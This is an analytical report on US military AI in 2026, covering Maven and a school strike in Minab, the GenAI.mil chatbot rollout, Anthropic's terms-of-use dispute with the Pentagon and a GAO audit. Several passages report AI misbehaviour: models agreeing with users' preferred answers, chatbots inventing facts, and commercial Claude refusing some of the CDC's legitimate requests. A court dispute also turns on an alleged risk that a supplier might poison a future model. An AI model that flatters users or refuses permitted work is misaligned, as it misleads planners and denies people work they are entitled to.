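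The first missile struck at about 11:20 a.m., when teachers were sending children home because the war had begun. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and that the second missile hit that room.

At night, the same missiles would probably have killed far fewer people, even with the wrong label in the database. Commanders may have had good reasons to attack that morning, such as surprise, but they could perhaps have waited until dark to strike a building presumed to be part of a base.

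### How many people died

Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name and puts the death toll at 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, a figure that includes a six-month foetus.

Early reports mostly gave higher death tolls. Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. That would make 182, but other reports give 168 as state media's total for everyone killed, so CNN's figure may be a mistake.

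The best-supported number is about 157. Airwars looked for other sources on each person on the prosecutor's list and found them for 152 of the 156.

### Where each check failed

| Step | What could have caught the error | What happened | Did it rely on the database entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the database | An analyst with satellite images | The analyst saw the school, but the note never reached the main database | No |
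| Developing the target | Automatic warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them | Only on its date |
| Recommending the target | Maven | It raised no flag | Apparently |
| Vetting the list | Targeting staff | They had far less time than in past wars, and some trusted Maven too much | Apparently |
| Assessing the risk to civilians | Civilian-harm specialists | None of them reviewed the site | Not necessarily |
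| Approving the strike | Commanders | They approved it | Apparently |

The analyst who looked at the satellite images had independent evidence but no influence on the strike. Those who could influence it seem to have relied on the same wrong entry. Adding more people at the vetting stage would have helped little unless they had another source.

An independent check would have taken little effort. The images were commercial and the website was public, so a person without a security clearance could have found the school. If, for example, 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets were buildings with old files, and comparing each with a recent image and an online map took 15 minutes, the checks would have taken 125 hours, or a little more than one ten-hour day for 12 analysts.

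Staff had been developing targets for years and could have checked many of these buildings long before the order, even if the order came late. If surprise was valuable, the commander could still have struck the buildings with fresh intelligence first and left the others for the next day, since buildings don't move.

### Over-reliance on Maven or ignored warnings

Bloomberg's sources describe a misunderstanding about what Maven would do. Staff who expect software to flag stale intelligence will make an error of omission by treating an unflagged target as one that has passed a check.

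Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is probably right about the data, which came from the government. The rest of its statement makes the misunderstanding look worse, because some users were counting on the software to find bad intelligence, which Palantir did not consider its job. The Pentagon's Maven office or the users' instructors should have told them about this limit, though showing on screen when each target was last verified would have helped more.

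CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored these alerts. Two said commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

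Both accounts can be true. Senior commanders could have dismissed the warnings in one program, while staff further down assumed that Maven would catch anything serious. The warnings may also have appeared beside so many targets that commanders stopped paying attention to them. However, people who read an alert and override it are accepting a risk, not misunderstanding the software, though they probably don't know how large the risk is. Israeli commanders reportedly accepted such a risk in Gaza.

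If over-reliance was the main cause, clearer displays and better training would address it. If commanders knowingly bypassed the warnings, the military needs an alert that blocks a strike until a named officer outside the planning team has checked the target, because an alert that users can dismiss themselves does little when everyone is in a hurry.

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common human one, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Bloomberg's later sources gave AI a larger role. They could draw on months of further investigation, but officials may also find it convenient to blame a machine. On balance, the error seems to have come from the wrong database entry, and Maven's speed seems to have left people less time to notice it.

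David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is consistent with the other accounts, since Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But human approval doesn't show how much the software contributed, as a person also approved some of the mistaken Patriot engagements in 2003.

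### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Before the war, the Pentagon dismantled most of its units that work to reduce civilian casualties, on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders. Bloomberg reported that the department cut their staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

The full team might well not have saved the school. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes for each, compared with 43 seconds for one person working alone. Even the larger team would have had to do most of its work before the war, for example by listing schools and clinics close to known bases. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation, so it should have been near the top of such a list.

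The specialists also worked for the commanders whose targets they reviewed. Someone willing to bypass a database warning might have bypassed the specialists too, although a colleague with a photograph of a playground is harder to ignore than an alert about the age of a file. The cuts removed one of the few checks meant to look for civilians, which probably made the mistake more likely, though nobody can say by how much.

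### What the inquiries found and what remains secret

The military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first.

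The third stage is a deeper review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source suspected leaders feared an embarrassing result. In 2025 the agency had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its director later lost his job.

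A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the incident required an investigator with no connection to Central Command or any agency involved in the strike. This is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But according to one source, the agency could have looked for similar errors in the target database while an outsider investigated who was at fault.

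Members of Congress say that the outside general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews, even though commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Similarly, before 2003, the Army's test results about Patriot's errors never reached the crews.

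The closest thing to an official admission came in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". In the same answer he called the school "an active IRGC base". That may have been a slip of the tongue, but it repeated the error in the database.

Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

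Several facts that would help prevent another such strike also remain secret, including who bypassed the warnings, how many other targets carried the same warning, and how many of Maven's recommendations staff rejected. It would be wrong to calculate an error rate of one in 13,000 from the school strike alone, because other errors, such as destroying an empty warehouse based on an old file, may never lead to a complaint.

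EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime because it was directed at a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A prosecutor would still have to answer the argument that everyone involved thought the building was part of a base, and the ignored warnings would be important evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) claims that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions because it used outdated intelligence. That claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and it seems hard to dispute if a recent photograph would have revealed the school.

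### A machine that checks the machine

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir says the software can catch inaccuracies "that human review missed". The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

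The open-source material may be the most useful change, because it gives analysts evidence from outside the military's own database. A program that only reread the old entry would find no inconsistency. It might flag the date, but it couldn't detect the playground. It could retrieve the 2019 note only if someone connected it to the system where the analyst left the note.

The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. A good reason for this limit is that a program could mistakenly relabel a missile depot as a school. But if nobody corrects an entry after Maven flags it, the error remains for every other unit and program that uses the database. Someone therefore has to be responsible for correcting each flagged entry by a deadline.

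The new checker could also encourage people to check less. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 with outdated intelligence, and analysts working alone catch half of them:

| Arrangement | Errors the software catches | Remaining errors the analysts catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | None | 50% | 10 |
| Software, with analysts as careful as before | 80% | 50% | 2 |
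| Software, with analysts who relax | 80% | 10% | 3.6 |
| The same relaxed analysts, in a region with few online records | 30% | 10% | 12.6 |

In this example, the software clearly improves results in well-documented places, even if the analysts become careless. In a poor rural district whose clinic has no website, careless analysts using the software do worse than they did without it. Staff who expected the old Maven to flag bad intelligence now have better reason to expect this of the new software, so it is more important that they know where it fails.

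False alarms could also cause trouble. If the software also flags 10% of the 980 good targets, it produces 98 false flags and 16 correct ones, so only about one flag in seven points to a real error. Checking 114 targets is much less work than checking 1,000, but commanders who bypassed warnings in February could bypass these too. The new rules for refreshing targets might prevent this if they apply even on the first day of a war. The Yeshiva World's account doesn't make clear whether an officer can waive them.

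Central Command could test the repairs by planting known mistakes in practice target lists, such as a school still listed as the barracks it used to be, and counting how many the software and the staff catch. The tests should include places with few online records, and some should run at the pace of 28 February. No such test results appear to be public. The reported repairs don't include rebuilding the civilian-harm team.

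Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". If credible evidence of grave harm to civilians emerged, the military would suspend the system in comparable missions, have someone independent review the data and the approval process, and publicly explain the system's role. He compares the rule to software companies' practice of stopping new releases when a service fails too often.

The rule would have forced the Pentagon to look for the cause of the Minab strike before continuing at the same speed. But suspending Maven might have left staff working by hand from the same faulty database, with less time for each target unless commanders also slowed the campaign. A narrower rule would suspend strikes on buildings that nobody had recently verified. This would address the apparent cause and let the armed forces keep using Maven for urgent threats.

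### The Somalia study

Supporters of military AI argue that it makes strikes more precise. Shabibi examined Somalia, one of the first places where it could have done so. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Maven's software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The programme's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American wars.

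Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study on 18 November 2026, with The Intercept's version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The study found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so researchers can compare the periods before and after December 2017 but can't reliably compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't.

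Other changes make it hard to attribute the increase in civilian deaths to Maven. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. US Africa Command also counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019, so civilian deaths would have risen by 80% between those years even if the average number per strike had stayed the same. Better reporting of civilian deaths and a change in the kinds of target could also have contributed to the apparent rise.

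The same problems limit what supporters can claim. Without the software, the rise might have been larger or smaller. The record from Somalia does not support the promise of fewer civilian deaths, though it also does not show that Maven caused more. To make it possible to measure Maven's effect, the military would have to release the date and place of each strike and say whether the software contributed. Researchers could then compare similar strikes, with and without Maven, under the same rules.

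Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven's role is better known. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

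If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. More accurate vehicle recognition would not have saved the men. The software may have put them in danger by drawing attention to a car that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

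## Commercial language models and the suppliers' terms of use

Few people in the US military use Maven, but almost all can now use a chatbot at work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, which write text in response to a typed request. It opened with a government version of Google's Gemini. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

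*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of people in the department using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43% of the workforce. In September, more than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). These figures don't measure how many users knew when to distrust the answers.

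### What staff learn about the tool

Users get mixed messages about how far to trust GenAI.mil. In his launch email, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start using it immediately and said that AI "should be your teammate". Lopez (2025) reports in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that the site tells users to double-check everything it produces, and that a green banner explains what information they may share. But the War Department (2025), as the administration calls the Defense Department, promised in its launch announcement that a connection to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", which gives users who believe it little reason to double-check.

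The connection to a search engine probably makes the model less likely to fill gaps with invented facts, because it can find relevant pages and base its answer on them. It can still find an outdated page or misread a good one.

Lopez also asked the tool what it could do for the department. The uses it listed included analysing satellite images and checking computer code for security flaws. A new user could easily mistake a model's description of its own abilities for a test result.

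The department offers free training, which it says will "build confidence in using AI". Confidence helps people who avoid a good tool, but it can make over-reliance worse. In December 2026, a year after the launch, the Pentagon was still creating "very basic" required training, according to Graham's *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (2026). This suggests that many of the first 2 million users never had to show that they could spot a wrong answer.

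Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before adding ChatGPT. These tests can show whether a system protects sensitive information, but not whether it can work out how much fuel a brigade needs.

It is unclear what GenAI.mil logs or whether anyone reviews the logs. Users need a military identity card to log in, so the department could presumably link each request to a person. It could also compare a sample of the model's drafts with the documents that staff eventually sent, to find out how often people correct mistakes. For now, the main check appears to be the user, sometimes followed by a supervisor who may not know which paragraphs came from the model.

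### A report to Congress in five hours

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI could cut the staff time needed for a yearly report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Staff load the relevant papers and the model writes a draft. Congress required roughly 1,400 reports in 2020. If each had taken 200 hours, the same reduction would have saved about 273,000 hours.

Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for one report and called it the best they had written in five years. Rogelberg points out that the quality of such work is still in doubt. The team was judging its own report, and Glassman didn't say which one it was. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quotes an instruction to "do the best you can", which doesn't set a clear standard of accuracy.

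Suppose the report is about a new missile, and staff upload twenty papers on its cost and its tests. At least four kinds of error could get through:

| Error | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The draft gives a test date that is in none of the papers | Comparing each statement with its source |
| Outdated fact | It uses last year's cost from a paper that a newer one has replaced | Asking the missile programme which figure is current |
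| Omission | It leaves out a failed test in heavy rain | Listing the main findings before reading the draft |
| Changed emphasis | "Serious doubts" becomes "areas for improvement" | Letting the testers read the passage about their work |

A quick read would probably miss all four, because the draft would still be clear and consistent. A spot check is not much better. If the report contained 150 factual statements and three were wrong, a reviewer who checked 15 at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one error. Checking all 150 at six minutes each would take 15 hours. If reading the papers and listing what the report must include took another ten hours, the whole job would take 30 hours, still 85% less than before.

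The reviewer should not be the person who wrote the request, because that person already has an idea of what the report should say. Lopez suggests that with three models on the site, users can get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers could expose an invented date, since different models may not invent the same one. But if all three work from a folder that contains the old cost, they will probably all repeat it.

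These reports are also one way Congress checks the Pentagon. Lawmakers who never learn about the failed test can't ask about it, so a mistake in a staff office can weaken oversight of the missile.

### Why fluent models mislead people

Readers often take clear, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A language model can write equally polished paragraphs whether its facts are right or wrong. An analyst using targeting software can at least look at the vehicle it has identified, but a paragraph with false facts may contain nothing that looks odd.

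Models also tend to agree with their users. If a planner asks why the northern route is best, the model may make a good case for it without mentioning that the southern route is safer. In the trial where doctors answered before the AI did, the AI's list often contained all of their initial diagnoses. A planner who wants a second opinion should ask the model to compare the routes without saying which one they prefer.

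The third difficulty is that a model's ability varies from task to task in ways that people don't expect. Suppose an office uses a model for 900 letters and summaries, with a serious error in 1% of them, and for 100 calculations about unfamiliar equipment, with a serious error in 20%. That makes 9 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. The overall error rate is only 2.9%, but more than two-thirds of the errors are in a tenth of the work. Staff who learn to trust the model on letters will be badly prepared for its errors in the calculations.

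The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, warned in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) that chatbots can invent facts and write poor summaries. Some of the studies it cites tested much older chatbots, including Google's Bard, so they are weak evidence about current models. The paper also warns that automation can leave people worse at stepping in. This warning is less dated because it rests on decades of research on users, which the National Academies reviewed.

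### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Civilian benchmarks in mathematics or programming show that a model can solve hard problems, but those problems usually come with all the necessary information and an answer that someone can verify. A military planner may be working from old maps and contradictory reports, against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Some of the relevant facts are classified, so they probably weren't in the model's training data. Benchmarks also don't usually test how a tired officer decides whether to use the model's answer.

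A few defence benchmarks exist. In 2024 Daniel Ruiz and John Sell of the US Army's Research and Analysis Center described MilBench, which tests knowledge of the Army with questions based on its doctrine and exams. In 2025 EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes models for the military, published four test sets on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. It reported that its own small model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on nearly all of them. That result is useful for soldiers without an internet connection, but the company wrote the tests and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

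In 2025, CSIS and the company Scale AI gave seven models hundreds of foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation more readily than others. A staff officer would benefit from knowing this before asking a model for advice in a crisis, although most such questions have no agreed right answer.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested in these results. There appear to be no public results on any defence benchmark for the versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok that GenAI.mil offers now. The Pentagon tests some models privately. When Anthropic supplies a new version of its Claude models, the Pentagon and cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these tests but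 does not give Claude's scores.

### Which uses Anthropic barred

A supplier can also act as a check by writing limits into its terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, and in July 2025 won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

Its terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The court's order shows how little Anthropic could do to enforce this:

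| Safeguard | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Terms of use | A longer list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with the two bars |
| Access after delivery | Not described in detail | Anthropic can't see prompts, change the model or switch it off |

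If a unit had used Claude Gov to pick targets for an autonomous drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the press or a contractor. The risk scores could help the department notice such a use only if someone there reads them.

The two bars were also narrow. They presumably didn't cover decision support such as Maven, where people approve each strike, and they didn't stop someone from sending Congress a wrong figure. Most of the misunderstandings likely among 2 million users fall outside them.

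Stricter controls can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal in a military hospital could delay urgent work.

### Reliability and lawful use

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

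On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made this demand general policy. Its section "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" called for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the strategy's aim of an "AI-first" force, and a speech in which Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

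Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Michael reasons for the bans based on both technical concerns and the company's values. Training and testing Claude had convinced Anthropic that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. As for values, Anthropic thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

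The Pentagon replied that deciding on lawful uses is the government's job. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, likewise argues that a company shouldn't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

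The department also worried about how quickly it could get exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. But nobody defending a base against incoming missiles could wait for a reply, so any exceptions would have to be settled beforehand.

However, a lawful use can still be a mistake. No law forbids a staff officer from asking a chatbot whether a bridge will carry a tank, but the answer may be wrong. Even for weapons, where the law requires precautions, the people who apply the law need to know how often the model fails. An "any lawful use" clause settles who decides, but doesn't provide that information.

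### The designation as a supply-chain risk

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out, or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

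Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March.

The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had also negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called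 the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The National Security Agency began to deploy it in the spring, according to news reports that the court cites. It's difficult to see why officials would have done this if they really expected sabotage.

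### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the label in San Francisco and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to do the same. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's concern about judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

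Their final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
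| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The judge found no evidence for this and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling doesn't oblige it to buy Claude.

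The D.C. Circuit majority took the risk from future versions more seriously. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new model, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This reasonably describes a buyer's dependence on its supplier, but it applies to Google and OpenAI too. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a company's open enforcement of its own terms.

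At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority called the model unpredictable and a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons relied on much the same premise. If nobody can fully predict what a model will do, that is a reason both to be careful about its supplier and to keep the model from choosing whom to kill.

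The label under the 2018 law remains in force, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported after the September ruling, so Anthropic is still shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

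### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. His opinion is not neutral, because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his company's place.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Little of the wording is public, but the January strategy suggests that the agreements allow any lawful use. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns. Those suppliers may have done so privately or built limits into their models, but the public can't tell.

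Suppliers also change their rules. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in February 2025. Such rules give soldiers and civilians little lasting protection, because a company can remove them whenever its strategy changes.

### Who should decide what a model is ready for

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where its tests went wrong, which the Pentagon can't easily find out. Its warning about autonomous weapons is also more credible because it went against the company's immediate commercial interest, whereas suppliers more often exaggerate what their products can do. But Anthropic also had a reputation for caution to protect, and it couldn't see how units used Claude. It told the court that, apart from the dispute over terms, its government customers had given it only positive feedback. Claude probably did make some serious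 mistakes in their work, and news of them probably never reached the people who could have fixed them.

The government is more accountable to the public than Anthropic is. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon's own directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, whatever the supplier's terms say. Anthropic's restriction is therefore partly redundant when the directive works well. But in 2025 the department halved the office that oversees such tests, so a second safeguard is more valuable now than before.

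Anthropic's two bans should be considered separately. How much surveillance of Americans the law should allow is a political question, and a company has no special right to settle it, though it can refuse to sell. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question that Anthropic and the Pentagon could test. If they agreed that Claude must misidentify people in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, they would need almost 3,000 realistic trials without an error. Anthropic could agree to lift the second ban for any version that passed. Without such a test, Anthropic might keep the ban after the weakness that justified it had been fixed, or the Pentagon might ignore a weakness that remained.

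HFES wants Congress to prohibit AI in critical uses, including defence, unless developers have tested it in context and people can oversee it. Applying this rule to every use of GenAI.mil would be excessive, because some uses, such as drafting a letter about parking, can do little harm. For weapons and targeting, the rule is close to what the Pentagon's directive already requires of autonomous weapons.

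The dispute may also discourage suppliers from giving warnings. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority answered that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, so a company that signs should be free to speak. But Michael's memorandum also counted an executive's questions about an operation as increasing the risk. A supplier that reads it might reasonably decide not to share its doubts about a model.

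A duty to warn would avoid some of this. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses before each new version enters service, and protect them from being excluded for doing so. The Pentagon would still make the final decision but would have to record why it went ahead, and units would report failures back to the supplier. Much of the record might have to stay secret, so an inspector from outside the Pentagon would need access to it.

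## The 2026 audit of the Pentagon's responsible AI programme

The United States already has an outside inspector with access to some of the Pentagon's secrets, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the 1980s, when it was called the General Accounting Office, it examined the tests of Aegis. In 2024 a Senate committee asked it to review how the Defense Department was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. GAO can't stop anyone from using a system, but it can expose problems, recommend remedies and ask Congress to require them.

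### Principles, tenets and 64 tasks

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's programme for making military AI lawful, reliable and trusted. It is based on five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the staff involved understand how a system works and can audit it. "Governable" means that staff can switch a system off if it does something they did not intend.

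In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. For the software that marks rocket launchers, they would mean roughly this:

| Tenet | What it would mean for the launcher software |
|---|---|
| Governance | A named body oversees the software and answers for it |
| Warfighter trust | Analysts train on it, and testers measure and monitor its reliability |
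| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Engineers manage its risks from design to retirement |
| Requirements validation | The Army's formal requirements cover responsible use as well as speed and range |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | The department shares methods with companies, universities and allies |
| AI workforce | The Army recruits and trains people who can do the rest |

A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, and assigned each to a part of the department. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance and provides services such as training. The "components", meaning the armed services and defence agencies, carry out much of the plan and have to find their own staff for it. This division makes sense because the Navy, for example, knows its own systems best, but it also means that the components may not follow the CDAO's guidance,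 however good it is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction.

The programme also has two aims that can conflict. The 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" so that units adopt AI faster. This is a reasonable response to under-reliance, but an analyst who over-relies on AI and approves every mark also shows no hesitancy. A department that judged trust by how widely people used its software would count that analyst as a success.

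### How far the plan had got

GAO studied the department's guidance and records, interviewed officials and surveyed ten components. According to the CDAO's records, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out.

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares GAO's count with the department's own targets, which were to complete 56% of the tasks by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The 35 finished tasks come to just under 55%, so the department was still one task short of its 2024 target 18 months after that fiscal year ended. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about five months.

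The percentage is a poor measure of the quality of the systems, however. It counts a task such as appointing a Responsible AI lead, which components completed early, the same as building a tool to measure errors. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO tracked finished tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. A member of Congress who heard that the plan was 84% complete could easily misunderstand the figure and conclude that the department's AI was mostly reliable.

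The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was meant to help the components, was also short of staff. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was restructuring. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division, compared with about 38 if every post had been filled. The division doesn't have to inspect every project, but three people can't give much help to the units that ask for it.

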